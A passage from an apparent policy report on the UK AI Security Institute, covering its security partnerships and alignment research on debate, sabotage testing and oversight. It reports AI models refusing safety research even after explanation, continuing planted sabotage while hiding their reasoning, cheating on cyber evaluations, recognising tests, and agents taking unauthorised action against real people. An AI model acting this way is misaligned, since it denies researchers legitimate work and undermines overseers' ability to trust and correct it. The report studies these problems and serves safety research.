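Delay is the easiest to estimate. A recruit who expects to start within a week may wait a month for SC or three months for DV. The *SC* guidance pack advises applicants not to resign from their current job until they have a decision, so their notice period adds to the wait. Government policy allows conditional appointments during vetting, so AISI could start people on unclassified work. It can do much less about the residence requirement, which for a newcomer means two years before SC and perhaps ten before DV.

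Unequal access to information is harder to measure. Suppose Ana, Bruno and Clara all join a team that tests models for hacking ability, and Bruno gets SC and Clara gets DV. GCHQ sends AISI a TOP SECRET report on a technique that foreign hackers are using. Clara can read it, Bruno might see it once under supervision, and Ana can't see it at all. Clara can suggest that the team add a certain kind of task to its tests, but she can't explain why, and Ana can't tell her if she has misunderstood the report or chosen a poor task. The team loses some of the criticism that makes open research reliable, on a question where mistakes could have serious consequences.

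The team would also depend heavily on Clara. If she left, Bruno could not replace her for years, and a new recruit with the right background would need DV unless they already held it. AISI could reduce the risk by borrowing cleared staff from other agencies or hiring more people like Beaumont. But someone who has spent a career in intelligence may not know how to get the best performance out of a new model.

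Policy staff are probably also more likely than researchers to hold clearance. The nationality rules make non-technical staff more likely to be British or long settled in the country, and AISI recruits some of them from the national security community. Many of its technical staff come from an international field and may have arrived recently. If so, the people who can read the most secret evidence about a threat are often not the ones who understand the model best. This matters less if enough researchers hold SC or DV to connect the two groups, and there may be enough among the more than 100 technical staff.

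Alignment researchers, who rarely need secret information, should bear fewer of these costs than colleagues who test models for hacking or weapons skills.

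## Work with defence, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies

AISI depends on other parts of government for much of what it knows about hostile states and criminals. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI named the NCSC, LASR, Dstl and the national security community as partners that give it insight into existing threats, but it wrote less about what they receive in return. There is a fair amount of public evidence about the partnership with the NCSC, but almost none about the one with Dstl.

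### GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre

In *Securing the age of AI*, the NCSC's technical director for AI security research, whom the agency names only as Kate, told Powell that AISI is largely responsible within government for testing AI safety. The NCSC joins in where the subject overlaps with its own, particularly on models that are good at hacking and on how well their safeguards hold up.

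The NCSC contributes knowledge of attackers, some of which is public. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, it expected AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new kinds of attack. It thought only highly capable states would soon get the full benefit, and most other groups would adapt commercial or open-source models. It made this forecast before the sharp rise in models' hacking skill in 2026. A secret version would presumably name the groups and describe their methods.

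In return, the NCSC gets measurements of what new models can do and advice from people whose job is to break safeguards. Two posts in AISI's blog index name the NCSC as a collaborator. Kate and Robert Kirk, an AISI researcher, wrote the earlier one, listed as *From bugs to bypasses*, in September 2025. It covers bug bounties, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws, often for payment. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to use them to find ways around their models' safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kate and Kirk supported the idea but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that such a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, fix known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to reproduce.

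The later post, the AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* (spring 2026), introduces joint advice on using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response. Both posts give general guidance, so people without clearance could probably have written them.

No post in the index names GCHQ itself. Outsiders can only infer what AISI does with the rest of the agency from signs such as Beaumont's move from GCHQ to run the institute.

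### From a threat to a test

In the cyber section of its research agenda, AISI describes in general terms how it intends to turn knowledge about attackers into a test of a model. An invented example of a threat is a foreign group that wants to use AI to cut off a city's water.

AISI and its partners, including the NCSC and LASR, start by trying to identify scenarios in which AI could help someone cause significant harm. Examples in the agenda include attacks on critical national infrastructure and the growth of profitable cybercrime. A water company is a plausible target because, as Kate told Powell, many infrastructure operators rely on industrial control systems that were not designed with security in mind.

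AISI then works out what a model would need to be able to do. To help attack the water company, the model might need to find a flaw in the software that staff use to log in remotely, map the office network, reach the pumps from there, and send commands without setting off an alarm. AISI also asks how much expertise the attackers would need to get this help from the model. In 2025 it planned to study which abilities were likely to be bottlenecks. If the group can already do everything except reach the pumps, a model that solves that one problem is dangerous even if it is mediocre at the rest.

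Next, AISI builds and runs the tests. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests of skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reconnaissance and writing malware. The hardest required roughly the skill of a cyber security expert. Staff can run these tests quickly before a model's release, but the results often understate what a sophisticated attacker could achieve with the model. AISI therefore also uses "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work together with the model to look for the limits of its ability and measure how little human help it needs to finish a task. The agenda included plans for practice networks that imitate company and industrial systems. By late March 2026, AISI had tested seven models on two practice networks of its own.

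AISI tells developers about worrying abilities and weak safeguards, and shares findings with the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners. It also tries to estimate real risk from test scores, which is harder. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that an agent's measured ability changes when it is allowed to use more computing power. Kate told Powell that test environments always differ from real operations and that nobody can test an AI system for everything. She concluded that organisations should design their systems so that a failure does limited damage.

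Classified knowledge would enter this process mainly at the beginning and the end. At the beginning, an intelligence report might show that the group has already broken into a water company's office network and got stuck there, so AISI would know which ability to test. At the end, somebody has to judge how well real British networks would hold up, and their weaknesses are likely to be secret. Secrets matter much less in between, because a researcher doesn't need to know who wants to move between two networks to build a good test of whether a model can do it.

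This account of where AISI uses classified information is an inference from the agenda. No public document describes classified information changing a particular AISI test.

### Finding weaknesses in government systems

The most measurable result of the partnership with the NCSC is in defence. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3) is a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long pilot in 2026 that used frontier models to look for flaws in government software. GC3 wanted to know whether high scores in AISI's evaluations meant that models could find and fix real vulnerabilities.

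GC3 ran weekly sessions at which teams from nine government organisations examined code the government had already published. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. Each team built its own tools. One team passed the code through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and then had a person check the results. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then used AI models to investigate what it flagged and to assess whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a larger attack.

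The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. One serious flaw was in the code for an important digital service on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share software. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated process would run part of the comment as a command. GitHub's usual protections against unknown contributors did not apply because the process was started by the comment rather than by the proposed change. An attacker could have stolen access credentials and tampered with the software.

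GC3 reported that it had found no sign of anyone exploiting any of the 407 weaknesses and that departments had fixed all the critical ones. It concluded that the design of the system around a model mattered more than the choice of model, which was consistent with AISI's research. It also noted that the agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them.

In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credited two pilots with helping to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities. If the first accounts for 407 of these, the second accounts for around 600 or more, but the announcement did not describe it separately. "Potential" is an important qualification because some of the 407 were flaws that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. GC3 also did not claim that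 departments had fixed every one.

Even so, this is good evidence that AISI's work is useful to the government's cyber defenders, but weaker evidence for combining AI research with secret work. GC3 chose published code partly because it could share that code with AI companies with little extra review, so the teams had no obvious need for classified information. The planned second phase will also cover closed code, where access and clearance could matter more.

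AISI also tried the method on its own research platform. The institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for badly configured parts of the platform.

The partners have since begun working on a problem closer to loss of control. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the NCSC and AISI were studying how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) that the culture and media department, which now has a cyber minister, would also take part. Ministers were also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight.

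The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, from the summer of 2026, disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Responding to an incident like this requires people who can contain an intrusion and people who can work out why the model did it. It is probably the best public example of a problem where AISI's security partners and its alignment researchers need each other.

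### The Home Office and the police

The partnership on crime is similar but less secret. AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, national security bodies and law enforcement to map how criminals might use frontier AI to harm people in Britain. It then looks for where a model would help criminals more than an ordinary internet search or the dark web. AISI tells developers which criminal requests their models fail to refuse. It also planned to share its results with the government so that police could decide where to put their resources.

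*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, is the most detailed public product of this work. The researchers worked with law enforcement and policy experts to build tests around romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They chose these crimes because they are common and harmful, using sources that included the City of London Police and Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. Each test involves a conversation of several turns, an improvement on AISI's earlier tests of single questions. The tests still cover only text, so they don't cover a scammer who uses AI to imitate a chief executive's voice.

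The study also shows that the police may have little to offer. Criminals try to hide what they do, and incident reports rarely record which AI model the criminals used or how well existing defences worked. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* described an Alan Turing Institute project that spent four months consulting government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe. If the police are as badly prepared as the title suggests, AISI can't expect them to provide the kind of detailed knowledge that the NCSC has about hackers.

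AISI proposed to fill part of the gap by working with AI developers and law enforcement to study real criminal prompts. That could mean examining what users had typed, and the agenda gave no details of any privacy limits.

AISI also works with government and outside experts to prevent people from making and spreading AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It described its approach in a December 2025 post.

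### LASR and Dstl

LASR is younger and much smaller than AISI. A minister announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). That is about an eighth of AISI's budget for 2025/26. Sims described the sum as a first round of funding meant to attract investment from industry.

Accounts of who founded LASR differ slightly. Its own announcement listed the government, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company that leads LASR's work with industry. The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* named the government partners as the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ and the NCSC. Plexal and Sims also included Dstl and AISI. AISI was therefore probably a partner from the start, although Oxford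 did not list it.

LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives its purpose as strengthening national security and defence while supporting commercial advantage. It covers threats "to and from AI". An early news report, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, said that AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. Both work on attacks against AI systems, such as data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used to train a model. But LASR also helps companies develop and sell security products, which is not part of AISI's job.

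The research agenda shows that LASR helps AISI choose cyber scenarios, but AISI did not explain what LASR gets in return. The closest thing to a joint product is an October 2025 study that AISI worked on with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which suggested that data poisoning attacks may be easier than people had believed. The summary doesn't mention LASR, so the study may have been a separate collaboration.

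Dstl is the least visible partner. In 2025 the UK government said the partnership was for assessing the risks of frontier AI, which could describe almost anything AISI does. In December that year, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) referred to "defence science agencies" that worked closely with AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats, which almost certainly include Dstl. No title or summary in AISI's blog index mentions Dstl.

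Dstl's most likely contribution is expertise in chemical and biological weapons, the subject on which AISI publishes least. A Dstl scientist could judge whether the anthrax recipe that AISI's testers extracted from a chatbot would work. In return, Dstl would learn early what new models can do, which would help it advise the armed forces on future threats. Neither body has confirmed this arrangement.

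### Military AI

These partnerships mostly address what enemies and criminals might do with AI. The safety of the armed forces' own AI is a separate and increasingly important question. In a parliamentary answer published in July, the Ministry of Defence described a shift towards AI and autonomy as an immediate priority (UK Parliament, 2026). The government is investing more than £5 billion in autonomous systems over four years.

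There is no public evidence that AISI has assessed any AI system used by the armed forces, or that its alignment findings have influenced what the Ministry of Defence builds or buys. No title in AISI's blog index, which runs to late October 2026, concerns a military system.

Ministers' statements suggest a division of labour. When an MP asked about an AI security strategy in early 2026, Narayan described a national security agenda that would support AI-enabled defence capabilities, and said AISI's work on emerging risks complemented that agenda. He did not give AISI any role in checking those capabilities.

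The lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because the Ministry of Defence would probably keep such work secret. In *Electronic Warfare*, Pollard (2026), a defence minister, refused to describe the scope of a project called AI Enabled Cyber Defence. He said the ministry does not routinely comment in detail on its AI projects because this could reveal sensitive information about its systems. In *Nuclear Weapons*, Pollard (2026) answered a question about AI and Britain's nuclear-armed submarines by saying that research was under way to understand and reduce the risks of using AI in sensitive defence work. AISI could be contributing to that research, but Dstl is a more obvious choice because it is part of the ministry.

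AISI's findings could also reach the armed forces indirectly. Its alignment papers are public, and anything it tells Dstl has in a sense already reached the Ministry of Defence. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anyone who wanted to build a military cyber tool on that model would need to know this. But a test of the commercial model could not show how a military version would behave, because the military version might have different training, tools and instructions, and an enemy might be trying to mislead it.

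### AI Now's objection

Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the Dstl partnership on the day ministers announced it. Khlaaf saw it as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence, just as the largest AI companies were offering their models for national security work. Khlaaf argued that these models have security flaws and that an adversary could extract sensitive data used to train them. Because these problems are hard to fix, a quick or partial review might approve a system before it was ready and so weaken national security. Khlaaf called for independent evaluation that meets the standard of safety-critical engineering and is insulated from partnerships with industry.

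One reply is that defence users need independent testing more than anyone, because their mistakes can kill people and secrecy keeps out the academics and journalists who find faults in civilian products. A government body with cleared staff is one of the few outsiders that could examine a military system. Khlaaf accepts much of this and has welcomed the possibility that AISI might investigate the risks. The disagreement is over whether AISI would be thorough and independent enough.

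AISI is independent of the Ministry of Defence, because it belongs to a different department and doesn't buy or operate weapons. Its independence from AI companies is more doubtful, because it relies on their goodwill for access to new models. The press release that announced the Dstl partnership also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. A different government unit negotiated the Anthropic agreement, but the agreement gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models AISI tests. However, AISI has published results that embarrass developers, including those on GPT-6 Astra, and there is no public evidence that it has softened a finding to please a company.

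Thoroughness is the harder problem, because AISI mostly tests general-purpose models, whereas safety-critical engineers ask how often a particular system will fail in a particular job and what happens when it does. AISI's safety case research comes closer to this, but it has mainly concerned how companies build and use their own models. AISI does not certify systems, so it can't formally give the approval that Khlaaf feared, but a defence official could still treat a reassuring AISI report as approval.

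Alternatively, AISI could set the standard and leave the testing to others. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest this for critical national infrastructure, where they expect the government to need British firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. AISI would help write the requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms. They acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its current remit and need a deliberate political decision. They do not discuss weapons. Extending the idea to weapons would also require the Ministry of Defence to give testers access to its systems, and the testers would need clearance.

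## The alignment research it publishes

Universities, charities and AI companies already do alignment research, and it rarely depends on state secrets. One reason for a government to employ people to do it too is that rival companies may show a government body models they would never show each other, and AISI has no product of its own to protect. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave another reason, that coordination is important and under-resourced. He had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, so he had inside knowledge of two of the companies that would have to coordinate.

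AISI publishes theory, tests of particular models, surveys of the field and free software. It also publishes research on control, including how to monitor AI agents.

### How debate is supposed to work

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This works badly when people can't tell whether an answer is good, and the problem gets worse as models become more capable than the people judging them. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One possible solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides which is right. Irving proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, years before he joined the government.

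Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large software change. A second system looks for faults and claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends its work by tracing through the function step by step. The second picks out one step, which relies on a software library, and says the library doesn't behave that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A judge then only has to check a version number rather than understand the whole change.

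Training then rewards the winner. If the truth is easier to defend than a lie, both systems should learn to be honest. In the original theory, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but might take an enormous amount of time. The proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

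### From training results to a claim of safety

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before anyone could rely on debate. They imagined a company that uses a slightly superhuman model for AI research. One copy answers staff's questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, on problems that would take people a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

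The developer would need to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to debate well. Neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Good debating means correct answers. Once training has reached that point, the model is wrong in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use. The company continues to hold debates about the model's answers and actions, and retrains it on the results.
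4. A small number of errors can't cause serious harm.

The second claim is hard to support because the developer needs debate for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line. This procedure could not be run in practice, but they assume it would usually reach the truth. A real debate follows only one line, but if the debaters are good, its outcome is evidence of what the full procedure would have found, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which is better. The developer would need a mathematical proof that debate agrees closely enough with the full procedure.

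The fourth claim depends partly on how bad actions are spread across sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model takes 10,000 actions in each session, that 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and that effective sabotage requires 50 bad actions in one session. The average session would have only 10, but a model trying to cause harm could take 50 in every fifth session and none in the others without changing that average. The developer therefore needs a limit that holds within each session. Retraining during the session should help, and resetting the datacentre is meant to stop sessions from building on one another, though the paper acknowledges that a model might interfere with the reset.

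### What nobody has proved

The biggest gap concerns the first claim. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments during training so that training can't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues write that they don't know how to rule it out. They list several ideas, such as training another model to predict how much reward the debaters are missing, but expect to need new ways of looking inside models.

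The human judges are another weak point. Their random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but training would reward a debater for exploiting a bias that most judges share. The plan also uses an AI system to imitate the judges, so the developer would have to show that the system imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters.

Some truths may also be hard to argue for. An experienced researcher often knows which experiment is worth running without being able to justify it step by step. And a false conclusion can rest on steps that each look fine, for instance if a debater changes the meaning of a word between steps.

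Even if all these problems were solved, the argument would apply only where a few mistakes are tolerable, which will probably not be true of the most dangerous systems. The authors conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques. They hope that a careful company could use it for early systems that do alignment research, and that those systems would help with the harder cases.

Experiments give debate only limited support. It has helped judges when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, but the benefit has mostly disappeared when everyone had the same information. The second case matters because a judge of superhuman research would have every document and still be unable to follow the research. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same criticism of debate and proposes a procedure based on mediation instead.

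Other critics question the aim or the method. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), honest debaters who follow the rules can still reveal information they should not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers borrowed the safety case from industries where engineers use it throughout a system's life, and turned it into a justification made after development. That seems true of some AI safety cases but less true of this one, which starts with how the developer trains the model and continues through its use.

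### An error in the theory

Before 2025, the main theoretical objection to debate was the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into very hard pieces, one of which is false. The honest debater may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it in a reasonable time, and in earlier versions of debate, that meant losing. The problem had also occurred in experiments with people.

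Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that one debater, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. Alice then chooses a claim for which she says his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob wins, because he can give her claims low probabilities and she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable.

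The paper proves that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using a comparable amount of computing power. An honest Alice can also always win if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not overturn the conclusion. If her argument is correct but unstable, the rules may reject a true answer, which is safer than accepting a false one. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in AI research have stable arguments.

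The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The definition of stability used the probability of each claim given the others, when it should have used the probability of each claim on its own. Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors. AISI had built its safety case around this theorem. The correction is a good example of why AISI does this kind of work in public, since colleagues with security clearance might not have noticed the error.

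The same three academics then improved on the result with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice defends a claim by saying that two thirds of the published papers on a subject support it, though a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice is lying about at least a sixth of the total. Bob picks at random one of the papers that she says support the claim. His chance of catching a lie is at least one sixth divided by two thirds, or one in four.

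If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one wrong paper would change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. Bob avoids even more checking when each claim breaks down into further claims. With 99 smaller claims at each of five levels, a full check would cover about 9.5 billion items. If Bob has a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, he has about one chance in 1,000 of reaching a false item in a single debate, so several thousand debates should be enough.

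Honesty is also a stronger strategy under these rules, because it is best for each debater whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues proved that no other set of rules can do substantially better on these problems if it uses only people's verdicts and assumes nothing about how they reach them. Getting debate to handle harder problems will therefore require assumptions about human judgement.

Another gap is that all these theorems are about what good debaters could achieve, and training might never produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should therefore centre on learning. Buhl and colleagues had identified the same gap a year and a half earlier, in the first of their four claims.

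### Testing models for sabotage

While the debate research is about how to train future systems, AISI's Red Team has studied whether existing models would sabotage safety research if they had the chance. It published early results for three Claude models in November 2025 in *Investigating models for misalignment*. The full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

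In each scenario, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. Its task might be to write training data for another model, summarise experiments or choose a monitoring system. The researchers varied four things:

- the purpose of the research, which could be routine, such as improving a model's mathematics, or sensitive, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself;
- the kind of work;
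- whether the work would change the tested model itself or a different one;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and invented the results of the commands the tested model ran. If the tested model refused or said it was being tested, Sonnet could go back to an earlier point and try something else. In most scenarios, Sonnet's instructions were to get the tested model to secretly sabotage the task.

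The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a sample of these concluded that every one in the sample was a false alarm. In most cases, the model had given a reasonable justification for doing something less than ideal.

Open refusal was much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the sensitive research. Their stated reasons included that models should be able to report wrongdoing and that an AI system should not take part in its own training. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not refuse in this way.

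The researchers also encountered refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text for the study because the research was about deception. In another case, it agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a Q&A explaining why the work was important, and Opus 4.5 still refused. Refusals are less dangerous than sabotage because people can see them, but safety researchers who rely on AI assistants would still lose time, mostly on the most important work.

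### Whether the models knew

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being watched. AISI tried to reduce this problem by copying the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in its simulations. AISI staff use Claude Code, so they had real records to compare with the simulations.

When the researchers simulated ordinary tasks from these records, the three Claude models could barely distinguish the simulations from real ones. Shown two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, the best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models identified the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably. They often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive, a problem that better simulated tools would not fix.

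The researchers also counted how often each model raised, unprompted, the possibility that it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5 per cent with it off. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent. Some of these models mentioned the possibility and then carried on as if the task were real, so the figures don't measure how often awareness changed behaviour. A low figure also doesn't prove that a model was fooled. GPT-5, for example, never mentioned a test, but AISI did not have access to its reasoning.

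### The tests of April 2026

AISI expanded the work for four newer Claude models: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the new set had 297 scenarios, and the models worked through each task without human help. AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused.

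AISI's summary does not give the number of runs per scenario, so it is unclear how low a sabotage rate the result of zero can rule out. If a model went through each of the 297 scenarios once, it could still have a true sabotage rate of about 1 per cent and show none. More runs without sabotage would rule out lower rates. In a company that gives its models thousands of research tasks a day, even a rate well below 1 per cent would be serious.

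A new type of test gave more worrying results. The researchers had another model produce realistic examples of sabotage, then cut them off partway through and presented them to the tested model as its own earlier work. The tested model could correct the problem, report it or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

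Mythos Preview also more often hid what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview's reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know the reason for the difference.

These results are less alarming than they may seem, because models are built to continue the text in front of them, and a model in real use might never be given a half-finished act of sabotage. One could be, though, in a company where several models work on the same project. AISI also thinks that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the other tests don't cover, but it has not shown this.

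When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. So after two rounds of work, AISI can say that these models did not sabotage research in situations they could recognise as tests. This rules out a model that misbehaves carelessly, but not one that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test.

Another difficulty is that a test that has never caught a saboteur might be unable to catch one. Souly and colleagues found it hard to adjust their AI grader because they had no confirmed cases of sabotage to show it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem at Anthropic by training models to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three of these models and did not flag either of two harmless ones. This is reassuring about obvious saboteurs, but a model that conceals its intentions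 would be harder to catch.

The tests also covered only one kind of misbehaviour. AISI reported in October 2026 that another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack in the institute's cyber-testing incident that summer.

### Whether oversight will get harder

In May 2026, AISI looked beyond individual models and asked how long anyone would be able to check what AI systems are doing. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They examined five sources of evidence about a model:

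| Source of evidence | Why it helps now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, including in tests | Many harmful actions are obvious, and models have a limited ability to game tests | Models recognise tests and adjust, or cause harm through actions that look innocent |
| Chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons | People and other AI systems can read it | New designs could move the reasoning into the model's internal state |
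| Internal activity | Researchers can interpret some of it | Further training may change how a model represents ideas |
| Memory | Current systems store memories as text | Future systems may store them as numbers, or keep learning while in use |
| Honesty training | Models may learn to admit what they have done | The honesty may not last outside training |

The paper concludes that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode unless developers act, and that newer methods are not ready to replace it. It identifies more than twenty ways this erosion could happen and rates them on the probability scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance. The ratings cover the period before AI systems can do all AI research and development themselves.

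Chain of thought is the most important example. Reading it has been one of the best ways to discover that a model is cheating or has noticed that it is being tested, but this is possible only because today's models reason in words. The experts disagreed about whether designs that reason without words will replace them. If they do, developers will lose this evidence, and AISI's own sabotage tests will become harder to interpret, because the researchers used the models' written reasoning to measure their awareness of being tested.

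The experts also disagreed about honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave to see whether it will. AISI's sabotage tests are honeypots. If the sceptics are right that honeypots provide little evidence about real behaviour, companies and governments should give good results from them little weight when deciding whether a model is safe to release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked.

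Taylor and colleagues recommended that developers use several kinds of oversight at once, measure whether each still works, and keep text-based reasoning and memory where they can. They also advised developers to leave their most informative sources of evidence out of training, because punishing a model for suspicious-looking reasoning may teach it to write reasoning that looks innocent.

This is a survey of informed opinion, so its probabilities are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. The number of pathways should not count for much by itself, because several could share a cause, such as models becoming more capable. Writing in a personal capacity, the lead author, Taylor, described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and said that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

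### Inspect

AISI's most widely useful contribution may be its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations. Inspect provides the code a researcher needs to send a model questions, let it use tools, hold a conversation over several turns and grade its answers. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for testing AI agents in isolated environments, a program called Scout for analysing transcripts, and an Engineering Playbook that makes public more of the code behind AISI's own evaluations.

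Inspect is a public good in the economist's sense, because one group's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate frontier models, have adopted it. Anthropic used it to build Petri, a tool for testing alignment automatically. AISI then built its sabotage tests on Petri, and so benefited from having given Inspect away.

Shared software also makes results easier to check, because another group can run the same test in the same way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an outside assessment of AI governance, rates AISI's accountability as adequate and cites Inspect as one reason AISI is more transparent than any voluntary scheme. However, developers can train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, which makes its results less informative.

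### Which of this needed a government

A university could have done the debate research, because the theory needed no special access to models. Two of the four people who wrote the safety case also had posts at New York University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and people at Google DeepMind and two American universities have since developed the theory further. AISI's main contribution was to pay people to connect the mathematics with the practical question of what a company should have to prove.

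The sabotage tests needed privileged access. Anthropic gave AISI models before their release and let it read the models' full reasoning. A good university group could use the free tools to run similar tests on released models, but it would get its results after the public had started using them, and it might not see the reasoning. AISI was in much the same position with GPT-5. Privileged access required the company's cooperation, which AISI had no legal power to demand. A company could in principle cooperate with a university in the same way, but AISI's position within government probably made the company readier to agree.

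The oversight survey falls somewhere in between. Academics often interview experts, but employees of competing companies may speak more freely to an official body that isn't a competitor. Some of AISI's staff also see reasoning records from several companies, which few academics can.

A university could have written Inspect as well, though academic grants rarely pay for years of maintenance.

None of these projects appears to have used classified information. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its methods and research objectives in full, so secret evidence may have influenced which subjects it chose.

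The debate research may have depended more on Irving than on the government. He had worked on debate for years before he joined AISI, and the latest version of the prover-estimator paper lists him at a new organisation called Resolution. In October 2026, AISI's alignment team was advertising for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks from AI agents.

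## Grants to outside alignment researchers

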